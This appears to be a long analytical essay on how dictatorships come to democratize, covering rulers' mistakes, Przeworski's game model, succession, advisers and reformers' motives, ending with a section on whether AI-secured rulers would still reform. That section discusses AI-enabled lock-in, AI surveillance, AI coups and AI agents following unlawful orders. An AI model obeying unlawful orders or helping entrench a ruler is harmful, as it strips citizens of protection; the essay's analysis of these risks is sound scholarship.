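Only three of these describe a regime that opened itself up by mistake: concessions that went further than intended, lost votes and covert reformers. Together they account for at most 40 per cent of democratizations, and the true share is lower because some cases, such as Gorbachev's, fall under two of them. Some of the lost votes were also in countries that already held contested elections, such as Senegal in 2000. The most common mistake, alienating the army, often led to a coup. The 74 per cent figure therefore counts cases in which errors helped to end a dictatorship, and rulers opened up by mistake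 in far fewer of them.

### How far to trust the count

As a check, a research assistant classified 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources without seeing the first coder's classifications. Both coders found a mistake in 12 of the 14, and their answers on this question matched in 86 per cent of cases.

They agreed less about what the mistakes were. According to the appendix, they matched in only half the cases on whether the ruler had needlessly alienated his civilian allies. The assistant found major domestic policy failures in 50 per cent of the episodes, and Treisman in 14 per cent. Each coder found three refusals to concede, but their answers on this question matched in only 64 per cent of cases.

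Treisman takes the assistant's longer list of mistakes as a sign that he had been cautious in his own. It may also mean that the categories can be read broadly. His coding instructions count an undetected plot as a mistake unless the security services did all that could reasonably be expected, and an election campaign as a mistake if the ruler could reasonably have run a better one. Almost every fallen ruler missed something, and strict and lenient readers will disagree about what was reasonable. This may be why only 3 per cent of the cases were coded as unavoidable.

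His main defence is that many rulers erred repeatedly. About two thirds of those who made one mistake made at least two (three quarters, according to Asterisk), so in those cases he could be wrong about one mistake without changing the verdict. This protects the result against scattered errors of judgement, but not against a standard that is too lenient throughout, which would add mistakes to every case.

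Opponents of the governments in Russia and Belarus took hope from the paper, and guests on a pro-Kremlin talk show spent an evening attacking it. Treisman's colleagues were ambivalent, and he answered them in the essay three years later. A common complaint was that calling a puzzling action irrational makes explanation too easy. He replied that such explanations take more work, because the researcher must establish what the rational choice would have been and then find out what the ruler was thinking.

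Others distrust any argument that depends on what might have happened. He answered that some alternatives require only small changes to history. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu, for example, could have kept his last rally off television until it was over, and Romanians would not have watched the crowd boo him live. That was certainly possible, but it is much less clear that it would have saved him, since the revolt had already begun in Timișoara several days earlier.

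Treisman thinks hindsight hides mistakes because it makes whatever happened seem inevitable. But it can also make a reasonable risk look foolish. Pinochet's confidence in 1980, for example, looks more foolish now than it did then.

The most serious limit is still that the study covers only countries that democratized. It includes General Galtieri, who lost the Falklands War and then his office, but not Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and ruled Iraq for another twelve years. If dictators who survive make as many mistakes as those who fall, a high share of mistakes among the fallen does not show that mistakes bring dictatorships down. Treisman makes no general causal claim. He suggests that a mistake matters most in a country where either dictatorship or democracy could last, and that it can tip such a country from one to the other. He thinks a mistake in a poorer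 country is more likely to produce another dictator.

### Przeworski's game

Treisman's count cannot show how a sensible reformer comes to make concessions that ruin him. Adam Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991) had already explained this with a game between the regime's softliners and the opposition. The numbers here are invented, but they follow the order of preferences in the game. As Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, describes it, the regime wants to keep power and would prefer to do so without using force. The softliners therefore value the possible outcomes as follows:

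- 4 for a broadened dictatorship, in which the opposition accepts a limited place inside the regime
- 3 for the status quo
- 2 for successful repression, which leaves a harsher dictatorship
- 1 for a transition to democracy
- 0 for an insurrection

The softliners move first. If they do nothing, they keep the status quo and receive a payoff of 3. If they open up, the opposition can either accept the limited place it is offered or keep organizing independently. If it organizes, the softliners must repress it or concede democracy.

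The last decision, whether to repress or concede democracy, determines the others. Suppose repression succeeds with probability *r* and otherwise sets off an insurrection. Its expected payoff is then 2 × *r* + 0 × (1 − *r*), or 2*r*, while conceding democracy is worth 1, so the softliners will repress only if *r* is greater than one half.

Now suppose the softliners believe that *r* is 0.8. Repression would be worth 1.6 to them, so they are ready to use it. They expect the opposition's leaders to see this and to prefer a few seats in a tame parliament to facing the police. The softliners therefore expect an opening to bring them 4, which is better than 3, so they open up.

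But the true value of *r* is 0.3, and the opposition, which knows the mood in the streets, suspects as much. It goes on organizing. Crowds grow, policemen hesitate, and the softliners discover their real chances. Repression is now worth only 0.6, so they concede democracy and get 1. They began with 3, planned for 4 and made no error of logic on the way. (If they had not discovered the truth, they would have sent in the troops, with a 70 per cent chance of an insurrection.)

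If the rulers had known that *r* was 0.3, they would have foreseen that they would not dare to repress and that the opposition would take advantage of this. An opening would have been worth 1 to them, so they would have kept the status quo. If *r* had been 0.8 and the opposition had known it, the opening would have worked as planned. With these preferences, democracy comes about only when somebody misjudges the situation.

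In Przeworski's second route, the hardliners make a different mistake. They allow an opening because they trust the softliner in charge to use force if it gets out of hand, but he privately prefers democracy. An accurate forecast of the crowds would not help the hardliners, because they are wrong about their own colleague.

Hermansson reached a related result with a simpler game, in which the regime and the opposition each choose between compromise and confrontation. Compromise is a stable outcome only if both sides like it best, so democracy "presupposes convinced democrats". He himself raised the objection that real opponents face this choice repeatedly. In Przeworski's version, a regime without convinced democrats can still end in democracy if it misjudges its own strength.

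The preferences can change over time. In SSRC's *Democratization Revisited*, Przeworski says that long-run developments must alter a dictator's situation until a compromise suddenly becomes possible. In the invented example, years of unrest and economic decline might reduce the value of the status quo from 3 to 0.5. Softliners would then open up even if they knew it would end in democracy, because they value democracy at 1. De Klerk made this kind of argument for negotiating while he still had the initiative. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, too, the elite chooses democracy because the alternatives have become worse.

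### A bad gamble or an error

The same game shows why it is so hard to tell a mistake from a gamble that failed. Suppose the softliners cannot tell whether *r* is 0.8 or 0.3, though the opposition can. Opening up is worth 4 to the softliners in the first case and 1 in the second. If good evidence makes the first case three times as likely as the second, opening up is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25 on average, more than the 3 they get by not opening up. They should open up whenever the chance that they are strong exceeds two thirds, but some who do will turn out to be weak and end up with 1.

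Przeworski's early paper *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* classifies softliners as risk-averse, so they would probably want better odds than these. A real softliner who opened up and lost is therefore more likely to have misjudged the odds than to have enjoyed the risk.

Treisman does not count a losing gamble as a mistake if it was the best choice beforehand. But he judges the choice by the real odds, rather than the odds as the ruler saw them. In a country where the police were never going to shoot, the chance of successful repression was low all along, so softliners who gambled on it and lost made a mistake of information, even if nobody in their position could have reasoned better. Treisman accepts this and points out that people do say "If I'd known, I wouldn't have made that mistake."

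His usage is the ordinary one, but it means that the 74 per cent includes both rulers who ignored what they could have found out and rulers who lacked information that nobody had. A better forecaster could have helped only the first group.

### Would better forecasts have kept regimes closed?

In Przeworski's game, a ruler with an accurate forecast does not open up. With reliable forecasts, from honest officials or from AI, most rulers who lost control of the changes their concessions started, and many who called votes that they lost, would probably have left things as they were, put off the vote or rigged it more carefully.

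Thirteen per cent of democratizations followed a ruler's refusal to make concessions. In 1848 about 0.5 per cent of the French population could vote, and the opposition was asking for 1 per cent. As riots spread, King Louis-Philippe called on Adolphe Thiers to form a government. Thiers begged him to accept a reform that would have let about 0.8 per cent vote, but the king said that he could not part with his majority. He had to flee to England in disguise, and the provisional government that replaced him held an election in which nearly all men could vote. In Mali, Moussa Traoré told his ministers that they were panicking for nothing, would not even make promises that he could have taken back later, and lost power in 1991.

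If either man had forecast events well, he might have made a small concession in time, and his country would have liberalized somewhat without, for the moment, becoming a democracy. Treisman says only that early compromises would have improved their chances.

Better forecasts could also have made some rulers less violent. In Bangladesh in 1990, the shooting of several students and a professor set off nationwide protests that brought down President Ershad. A ruler who foresaw this reaction would have avoided the shootings. But 12 per cent of democratizations followed a failure to repress or watch opponents, and in those cases better forecasts would have led to more arrests.

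These cases suggest that if rulers had forecast better, there would have been fewer democracies and more controlled openings. Some regimes would have stayed closed, while others would have made small concessions early.

This assumes that someone could have made the forecast and that the ruler would have listened. The first assumption often fails because people in a dictatorship hide their opinions from pollsters and may not know themselves what they would do in a crowd. Hermansson suggests that the 1989 demonstrations in Leipzig grew as in Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person joins once enough others have. In a group of a hundred people, one might be willing to march alone, one to join if one other person is marching, one if two are, and so on up to ninety-nine. All hundred will march. If the person who needed one companion instead needs two, only the first person marches.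 The two groups would look almost identical in a survey.

Accurate warnings do not always prevent these mistakes. Louis-Philippe and Traoré both received them from their own ministers. In a 2017 version of his paper, Treisman linked the common mistakes to overconfidence and the illusion of control, and an overconfident ruler can ignore a good forecast as easily as a minister's good advice. A forecast may also come too late. Pinochet had accepted the plebiscite in 1980, eight years before the polls of 1988.

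Better forecasts might also persuade some ruling parties to take the risk that the Kuomintang took. These parties would win a free election but do not hold one because they fear losing. Treisman's data do not include them, since their countries never democratized. They would be difficult to count in any other way, because a regime that never holds a free election leaves no record of how well it would have done.

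## Successors, advisers and conviction: who the reformers were

Few of the leaders who opened these regimes had founded them. Gorbachev was the eighth Soviet leader, De Klerk was the sixth National Party politician to govern South Africa since 1948, and Geisel was Brazil's fourth military president in a row. Juan Carlos and Chiang Ching-kuo owed their positions to the dictators before them. Pinochet, who had led his regime from the start, agreed to a vote he expected to win and then tried to overturn the result. Ghana's Jerry Rawlings was an exception who seized power himself and later competed in free elections.

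This proves little by itself, because a regime that lasts for decades will have more successors than founders. Stalin, Brezhnev and Xi Jinping were also successors, and they tightened control. To find out whether a change of leader helps, researchers have had to compare many such changes.

### When a dictator leaves

Some countries grow rich under a dictator for decades without becoming freer, then democratize within a few years of his departure. In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2014) tried to explain this pattern, using Spain as his model case. He combined records of who led each country between 1875 and 2004 with estimates of national income and the Polity index, which rates countries on a 21-point scale from pure autocracy to pure democracy. In undemocratic countries, higher income was associated with movement towards democracy if a leader had recently left, but made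 no measurable difference if the leader stayed.

Treisman lists 21 dictators under whom income per head rose above $6,000 in 1990 dollars. On average, their countries' democracy scores hardly changed while they ruled. In the decade after they left, scores rose in 16 of the 21 cases, and the average gain was 8.1 points, compared with 1.1 for undemocratic countries in general. Spain's score fell 14 points under Franco and rose 17 after him. The Soviet Union's score did not change under Brezhnev, then rose 7. Taiwan's rose 6 under Chiang Ching-kuo and another 10 after his death.

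A revolt can remove a dictator and bring in democracy at the same time, which would make the change of leader look more important than it was. Treisman therefore looked separately at 100 cases in which a leader had died of natural causes, since the timing of such a death usually has nothing to do with politics. Income still mattered. Ten years after the death, countries with incomes of $10,000 a head had gained 0.19 more on the same index, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, than countries with $1,000. Recessions and lost wars also led richer countries to reform, but only if the leader fell.

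His explanation is mainly about who survives in office. As a country develops, more of its new leaders have university degrees and grew up in a modern society, and some of these leaders permit reform. Those who do either democratize the country or soon lose power, so the dictators who last are mostly those who never wanted reform. In undemocratic countries, 58 per cent of leaders in their first year had a degree, compared with 36 per cent of those in their thirtieth.

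Leaders who reform tend to start in their first year. De Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC within six months of taking over, and Thein Sein met Aung San Suu Kyi in his fifth month. But Gorbachev did not ask for contested elections until his second year. Chiang fits this pattern least, because he had been president for eight years when he tolerated an opposition party, and Treisman's theory would predict that such a ruler would block change. New dictators are also more likely than established ones to reduce freedom, rewrite the constitution or start a conflict with another state.

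Other research gives less reason for hope. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. According to their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the same regime was still in power a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. After coups, revolts, term limits and other exits, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. When a regime collapsed after a leader's death, a new dictatorship followed 70 per cent of the time. By these figures, only about three of the 79 deaths led to democracy within a year.

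They explain this by the interests of the people around the dictator. Rulers who die in office have held power for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who leave in other ways. Their officials have had years to remove them and have chosen to support them instead. When the ruler dies, the same officials want to keep their privileges, so they have good reason to agree quickly on a successor. Highly personal dictatorships, which lack a strong party or army to settle the succession, collapsed in 22 per cent of cases, against 6 per cent for the others.

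In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) later looked at every way a long-serving ruler can leave power. Among leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years and left after the Cold War, the same regime was still in place a year later in 45 per cent of cases, a new dictatorship had replaced it in 31 per cent, and democracy had followed in 24 per cent. Democracy followed 48 per cent of the time after leaders who had ruled for less time, but only 8 per cent of the time after leaders who had concentrated power in their own hands for twenty years or more and were at least 65 when they left.

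The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different outcomes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz ask whether the same people and rules are still in place one or five years later. Treisman asks how much freer a country has become after ten years, and finds a strong effect only in richer countries. Brezhnev's death in 1982 changed little by the first measure, since the Communist Party still ruled in 1987, but it came shortly before one of the largest political changes of the century, which the second measure captures.

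Succession therefore makes reform possible but seldom produces it. Gregory points out in a Hoover Institution essay that Soviet leaders could have tried deep economic reform soon after Stalin's death, but that from 1930 to 1985 they kept the system and made only cosmetic changes. A successor can also turn on his predecessor without liberalizing the regime. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president in 2019 but kept control through the Security Council. Three years later his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, used protests to force him out and arrested some of his allies.

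Most dictators fear Nazarbayev's fate, and many refuse to name a successor because that person could gather enough support to remove them early. A few officials may then have to choose quickly among candidates who have spent their careers hiding their opinions. This makes it easier for a covert reformer to take power, as happened when the Politburo chose Gorbachev. In a review of the research on development and democracy, Treisman (2020) adds that in middle-income countries the outcome also depends on how well citizens coordinate.

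### Caplan's argument about succession

Bryan Caplan, an American economist, thinks succession is the main weakness of totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of life. He made the case in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, and gave its main steps in a blog post he wrote while working on the chapter (Econlib 2005). In the post, he observes that no major totalitarian regime lasted very long. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's, Stalin's successors greatly reduced the killing, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. If these were accidents, a future regime could learn from them and last indefinitely.

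To last, a totalitarian state would need successors as committed as its founder. But Caplan argues that a totalitarian state with freer rivals has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously behind. What they see there demoralizes them and makes them less willing to do what the founder did. He concludes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", a description that could include AI. The great political danger is a move towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to compare with. 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, cites his argument in its guide *Risks of stable totalitarianism* to explain how a global dictatorship might become permanent.

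Caplan (2010) applied the idea more bluntly in a later post, writing that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He thought Stalin, in the same position, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in charge.

One reader asked how a reformer could have risen through a system that should have filtered him out. Caplan answers a similar question in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, part of an online discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He argues that revolutions favour bloodthirsty believers who take risks, while a stable regime attracts cautious careerists who dislike killing, and that after two generations the careerists greatly outnumber the believers. Caplan considers Gorbachev a careerist and thinks he did not realize how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could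 have saved his power. Another reader suggested that dictators also remove anyone nearly as ruthless as themselves, leaving only milder people to succeed them.

Some evidence supports this softening. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression tends to ease in the five years after a leader goes, and eases most after personal dictators who ruled for twenty years or more. They warn that this may be a return to normal, because repression usually increases towards the end of a long reign. Soviet repression eased under Khrushchev, increased under Brezhnev and eased again under Gorbachev, whereas on Caplan's account each generation should be milder than the last.

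Caplan argues that inheritance selects least for ruthlessness, so hereditary dictators should be the most willing to give up power peacefully. North Korea is the hardest case for him. Kim Jong Il took over when his father, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994, and Kim Jong Un took over when Kim Jong Il died in 2011. Kim Jong Un still rules and hasn't loosened the system. The reader with the theory about ruthless rivals thought a family might be able to choose equally brutal heirs. A third reader replied that a family is a very small pool of talent and that brutality may not be inherited. The Kims are evidence that a family can choose brutal heirs, but other dynasties don't settle the question. Chiang Ching-kuo liberalized Taiwan even though he had run his father's secret police. Syria's Bashar al-Assad also inherited power from his father, and he fought a civil war to keep it until rebels drove him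 out in 2024.

Contact with freer countries does not reliably soften heirs either. Assad did part of his medical training in Britain, and Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, Caplan himself doubts that contact with foreigners would seriously endanger a totalitarian system and thinks its leaders are simply paranoid. He does not flatly contradict his 2005 argument, which is about future leaders, because here he is discussing Orwell's ordinary citizens. But if ordinary people can meet foreigners without endangering the system, it is not obvious why the officials who benefit most from it should be easier to demoralize.

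Comparisons with other undemocratic regimes also unsettled rulers. Gregory suspects that Soviet leaders worried most about China, a dictatorship whose economy was growing faster than theirs. De Klerk saw the white government of Rhodesia as a warning. Caplan is right that the character of successors matters a great deal, but he generalizes from only a handful of totalitarian regimes, and the successors in those regimes did not all act alike.

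### How ideas reached the leaders

Soviet foreign policy is the best-studied example of ideas reaching a ruler. Gorbachev and his advisers used the name "new thinking" for a policy of cooperation with the West instead of worldwide class struggle. Robert English, in *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), traced it to scholars and officials in research institutes and Party departments who had come to admire the West in the decades after Stalin's death. They read foreign books, travelled abroad, and shared their ideas long before any leader wanted them. English thinks Gorbachev had absorbed much of this before he took power. He had met Yakovlev, for example, on a visit to Canada in 1983.

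The National Interest's *How the Soviet Union Thought Itself to Death* suggests that Gorbachev changed later. In this account, he followed Gromyko in 1985 and 1986, seeking to tone down Soviet foreign policy and return to the détente of the Nixon years, and only then tried to go further. Both accounts could be true if Gorbachev already knew the new ideas but did not act on them until the familiar ones had disappointed him. His economic policy changed in much the same way at about the same time.

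Spilimbergo's *Democracy and Foreign Education* used data on foreign students since 1950 and found that people who studied abroad promoted democracy at home, but only if they had studied in democratic countries. Gift and Krcmaric's *Who Democratizes?* (2017) recorded where more than 500 leaders from the developing world who had held power for at least three years went to university. Its main definition of "Western-educated" was having studied in the United States or Britain.

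One study found that leaders who had attended Western universities were about four times as likely to preside over a transition to democracy as other leaders who inherited a similar political situation. The study gives two explanations. A Western university may teach future leaders to prefer democracy, and it may also give them friends and contacts abroad who change what they can expect to gain or lose by democratizing.

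Countries that are ready for reform might also choose Western-educated leaders more often. To check this, Krcmaric and Gift (2015), in *Say You're Leading a Country. Does Having a Western Education Matter?*, looked at leaders who took over after a predecessor had died naturally, and they report that the difference remained. But a natural death makes only the timing of the succession random, and the officials who pick the next leader may still prefer a graduate of a Western university because they already want to open up.

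*Western Promises?* (2026), a review of 94 studies, found that Western education can encourage democracy, strengthen illiberal rule or have little political effect, and described the empirical debate as thin. The cases compared here show little effect. Lee Teng-hui, who completed Taiwan's democratization, had a doctorate from Cornell University, but Gorbachev, Juan Carlos and De Klerk went to university in their own countries, and Chiang had studied in Stalin's Soviet Union.

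Advisers were closer to the decisions, but most reformers chose their own, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. Gorbachev promoted Yakovlev, and Geisel brought back Golbery knowing that the hardliners distrusted him. Leaders also ignored advice they disliked. Geisel's government did nearly the opposite of what Huntington recommended, and Gorbachev rejected his interior minister's proposal for round-table talks in 1990.

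The advisers' ideas had more effect when the leader already wanted change but did not know how to achieve it. Juan Carlos and Suárez wanted a reform that the Cortes could accept, and Fernández-Miranda wrote one. De Klerk's negotiators needed a way to protect minorities without an official list of races, and a law professor proposed a constitutional state.

South Africa provides the best evidence that advisers can change a leader's mind. De Klerk was still resisting reform in 1987, when the Broederbond had been debating it for at least a year. But when he explained his decision in 1990, he relied on what his security advisers had told him about the ANC's weakness. They may have given him new information about the risk more than they changed his beliefs.

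### Conviction or calculation

A ruler who believes in reform and one who merely finds it useful can take the same first steps and give the same speeches, so four other kinds of evidence are better for telling them apart.

If a reformer acted from conviction, we would expect him to have accepted losses he could foresee, since an unexpected loss is not evidence of what he was willing to give up. We would also expect him to have refused to use force when the army would probably have obeyed him, and his private papers and conversations to match what he said in public. Finally, we would expect him to have continued after reform began to hurt him, when a purely calculating ruler would have tried to stop it.

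| Reformer | Costs accepted | Force refused | Private record | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev | Ended the Party's guaranteed role in 1990, but did not foresee losing the country | Would not use it on a large scale, but tolerated smaller attacks | Chernyaev's diary largely matches his speeches, but also records his refusal to talk to the opposition | Sided with hardliners in early 1991, then returned to a new union treaty |
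| Juan Carlos | Gave up most of Franco's powers, but probably made his throne safer | Ordered the army to put down the 1981 coup | Little from the 1970s, and a memoir written decades later | Reform never turned against him |
| Chiang Ching-kuo | Few, since his party kept its majority in parliament | Did not arrest the founders of the DPP in 1986 | His diaries stop in 1979 | Died in 1988, before it could be tested |
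| De Klerk | Gave up white rule, but expected to keep a share of power | Avoided a crackdown in 1992, though what he knew about covert violence is disputed | Remarks from 1986 show him looking for a safe form of power-sharing | Went ahead after losing the argument over a white veto |
| Geisel | Gave up AI-5 only weeks before he left office | Approved further executions in 1974 and closed Congress in 1977 | The CIA's account contradicts what his representatives told the Church | Changed the electoral rules after the opposition gained seats |

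Gorbachev is the strongest case of a reformer acting from conviction, chiefly because of Eastern Europe. Soviet troops had crushed reform in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and he could have sent them again in 1989 but did not. He had practical reasons as well, since an invasion would have ended his improving relations with the West and cost money he did not have. But he also refused to use large-scale force at home when his own office was at stake, which is good evidence that he believed violence was wrong. The evidence that he was a convinced democrat is weaker, because he never stood in a national election while in power and dismissed the opposition's leaders as scoundrels.

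In 1990 de Klerk offered negotiations while he still thought he could control them, which either a convert or a shrewd politician might have done. By 1992 his plan had failed, and he continued anyway. This fits the "conversion" he described at the end of his life, but it also fits his fear that a long stalemate would wreck the economy. The 1986 remarks are slight evidence against a conversion, since they show him looking for a form of power-sharing that would leave somebody with Botha's authority.

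Juan Carlos's principles and self-interest almost always favored the same choices. Even in 1981, a king who cared only about his crown might have opposed the coup, because his brother-in-law had accepted a coup in Greece and later lost his throne. Chiang's motives were similarly mixed in 1986, when arresting opponents would have angered the American Congress, which controlled his arms supply. His diary might have helped show which motive mattered more, but it ends almost seven years earlier.

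Geisel does badly in the table on belief in democracy, but he was convinced that generals must obey the president. He risked being removed by hardliners when he enforced this by dismissing a regional commander in 1976 and his own army minister in 1977. Brazil's opening owed a good deal to this belief, which had little to do with voters' rights.

The tests are also biased towards reformers whose plans went wrong. Gorbachev and De Klerk had to show whether they would continue after losing control. Chiang died while his party was still winning, and Juan Carlos never faced a democratic majority that wanted to remove him, so neither could prove that he would have accepted defeat.

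## Whether rulers secured by AI would still have reasons to reform

Most leaders who opened their regimes had practical reasons to do so, whatever they believed. Officials ignored Gorbachev's decrees, de Klerk's police could contain a revolt but not end it, and Geisel's interrogation units had come to operate outside the army's normal chain of command. Artificial intelligence might one day spare a ruler such problems. An AI-secured ruler would rely on AI for surveillance, policing, the army or the economy to the point that revolt, disloyalty and economic need hardly threatened him.

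No ruler has yet been secured by AI, and research on AI and dictatorship is mostly about repression and control. Any account of how AI would affect reform therefore has to be inferred from cases like Gorbachev's.

### The case for permanence

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most ambitious argument that a regime could last indefinitely. It assumes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and concludes that a dominant group could then build an institution that pursued its chosen goals for at least millions of years. This would be a lock-in, a state of affairs that is extremely hard to reverse.

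States have fallen or changed for several reasons, and AI could remove some of them. Soldiers and officials have overthrown governments, or stood aside while others did, but AGI systems loyal to the regime could take over their jobs, and a regime far stronger than its population could defeat anyone else. Leaders have aged and died, and their successors have had other ideas, but medicine might end ageing, and AI systems can be copied. New technologies, from farming to the printing press, have spread new values or favoured new groups, but once one group is far enough ahead, no invention is likely to help a rival overtake it. Foreign states have invaded their neighbours or set them an unsettling example, and only something like a world government would stop that.

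The AI systems' goals might shift as they learned, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping an untouched copy of the original system to consult on hard decisions, resetting other copies often, and letting many of them vote. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the American constitution. He thinks there is more than a one in three chance that AI will start to speed up its own development explosively within ten years, but he is not very confident that a lock-in would follow.

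Finnveden and colleagues make claims about what is possible and only briefly discuss how likely it is. They assume that somebody will learn to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If nobody does, they expect AI systems with other goals to end up in charge, which would not help the ruler.

80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of permanent global totalitarianism at below 1 per cent. Such an outcome would require a totalitarian regime to arise, dominate the world and keep control indefinitely. The estimate does not cover a ruler who used AI to hold one country for forty years, although that is the ruler to compare with Franco or Brezhnev. It therefore gives little idea of how common AI-secured rulers might become.

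### Cheaper repression and false alarms

AI already makes repression cheaper. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average score on an index of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They think AI is a major cause, since software can sift messages, bank records and drone footage much faster than people can, and falling costs have put it within reach of poorer states. The index cannot show how much of the rise AI caused, because it also counts measures that don't require AI, such as internet shutdowns. Rulers still lose power. Young protesters with smartphones forced out the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh, and Hungarian voters removed a powerful incumbent.

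Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better AI will not solve the ruler's basic problem. Any system that flags people as risky needs a cut-off. A low cut-off leads the police to harass innocent people, who may turn against the regime, while a high one lets real opponents escape notice. Active dissidents are also so rare that false alarms would far outnumber correct ones. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch nearly all ten but wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

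They overstate the point when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, because the result depends on how accurate the system is and on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a second check, also 99 per cent accurate and with errors unrelated to the first's, examined everyone the first had flagged. About 100 innocent people would remain under suspicion. A third such check would leave about one, along with nine or ten of the real threats. AI could run these checks much more cheaply than human analysts. In practice the errors would overlap, since every check would depend on the same guarded messages, but more capable AI could still reduce false alarms a great deal.

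Anastasopoulos and Lian's point about adaptation is harder to answer. Once people learn which words, routes or contacts attract attention, they change them, and the system has to learn again. AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but much less reliable at picking out unknown opponents from millions of ordinary people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for a cycle of tightening and sudden loosening of controls. Their main example is China's pandemic health code, which rated each person green, yellow or red and could confine people to their homes. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities demonstrated with blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government dropped many of its pandemic controls, but it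 later detained some of the demonstrators. The Party gave up an unpopular health policy but kept its political controls, so the change did not amount to liberalization.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, find the Chinese evidence ambiguous. They note that recorded protests have kept rising as digital control has deepened, but accept that surveillance may be preventing other protests. They think AI helps governments most when they are still becoming authoritarian, because they can now buy ready-made versions of systems China took decades to build.

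Even imperfect surveillance could let a ruler put off reform. De Klerk negotiated partly because containing the revolt cost more every year and never ended it. If containment had been cheaper, his party could have waited longer, though Giliomee thinks it could have done so anyway.

### Police and soldiers who can refuse

Iran installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking the rules. In January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979, and the regime still needed people willing to shoot. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

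Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that this dependence is the main weakness of AI-backed rule, because a regime's henchmen "can shirk, defect, or disobey". Such refusals decided several of the earlier cases. In Moscow in 1991, special forces would not storm Yeltsin's headquarters. In Santiago in 1988, the police would not lift their cordon and the other commanders would not sign Pinochet's decree. Better surveillance would have made little difference, because the coup plotters and Pinochet already knew where their opponents were.

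Autonomous police and soldiers would make a great difference. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and thinks the need for human enforcers limits today's autocracies because humans "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". *Law-Following AI* warns of a similar problem in civilian government, where AI agents may follow unlawful orders more readily than human employees unless their designers prevent it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines risks that include an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders and coups that use military AI.

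If such forces worked and obeyed, a ruler would no longer have to fear soldiers refusing to fire, policemen looking away or a rival general marching on the capital. Brazil's officers would have lost one of their main reasons to withdraw, since machines do not form factions or resent the privileges of the intelligence service. Wrongful arrests would still anger people, but that anger would threaten the regime less, because crowds usually win by making armed men hesitate.

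Some of the other limits would remain. Citizens would still hide their opinions and change their habits, and the ruler would still depend on the people who built and maintained the machines. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, calls them "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. They could delay a warning or switch off a recognition system at a critical moment, and the ruler would not know enough to notice. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia tried to keep its IT specialists from leaving by deferring their military service and subsidizing their mortgages.

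Gunitsky limits this claim to the foreseeable future, and mentions a prominent AI researcher who is convinced that the systems will soon run themselves. Even if Gunitsky is right about the engineers, they would not necessarily help liberalize a regime. A group with secret control over the police could sell its support to a new dictator, as the Praetorian Guard did.

### Obstructive officials and striking workers

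Gorbachev turned to newspapers and voters because he could not make officials obey him. A ruler with the same problem today could first try monitoring officials with AI. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, points out that civil servants can resist abuses of power only because politicians cannot see everything civil servants do. AI reduces this protection by combining records that governments used to keep in separate systems.

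A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared data from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky reports that local governments found it intolerable and began to scale it back in 2019. Other governments want to replace officials altogether. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of the federal government's operations within two years.

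With tools like these, Gorbachev might have tried to enforce his economic decrees without holding elections. That probably would not have fixed the economy, because obedient officials could not have supplied the market prices and real owners his factories lacked. But he would have lost his most immediate reason for political reform.

AI could also reduce a ruler's need for willing workers. Wood argues that strikes and boycotts in South Africa made white rule so expensive that employers wanted a settlement. This pressure worked because employers needed black workers. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* predicts that AI will take over human labour, concentrate wealth and leave civil society less able to resist. A ruler with a largely automated economy could ignore a general strike, much as some oil-rich rulers can govern without taxing their people. No country is close to this. Until one is, automation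 could also increase the pressure to reform, by putting many people out of work while the regime still depends on the rest.

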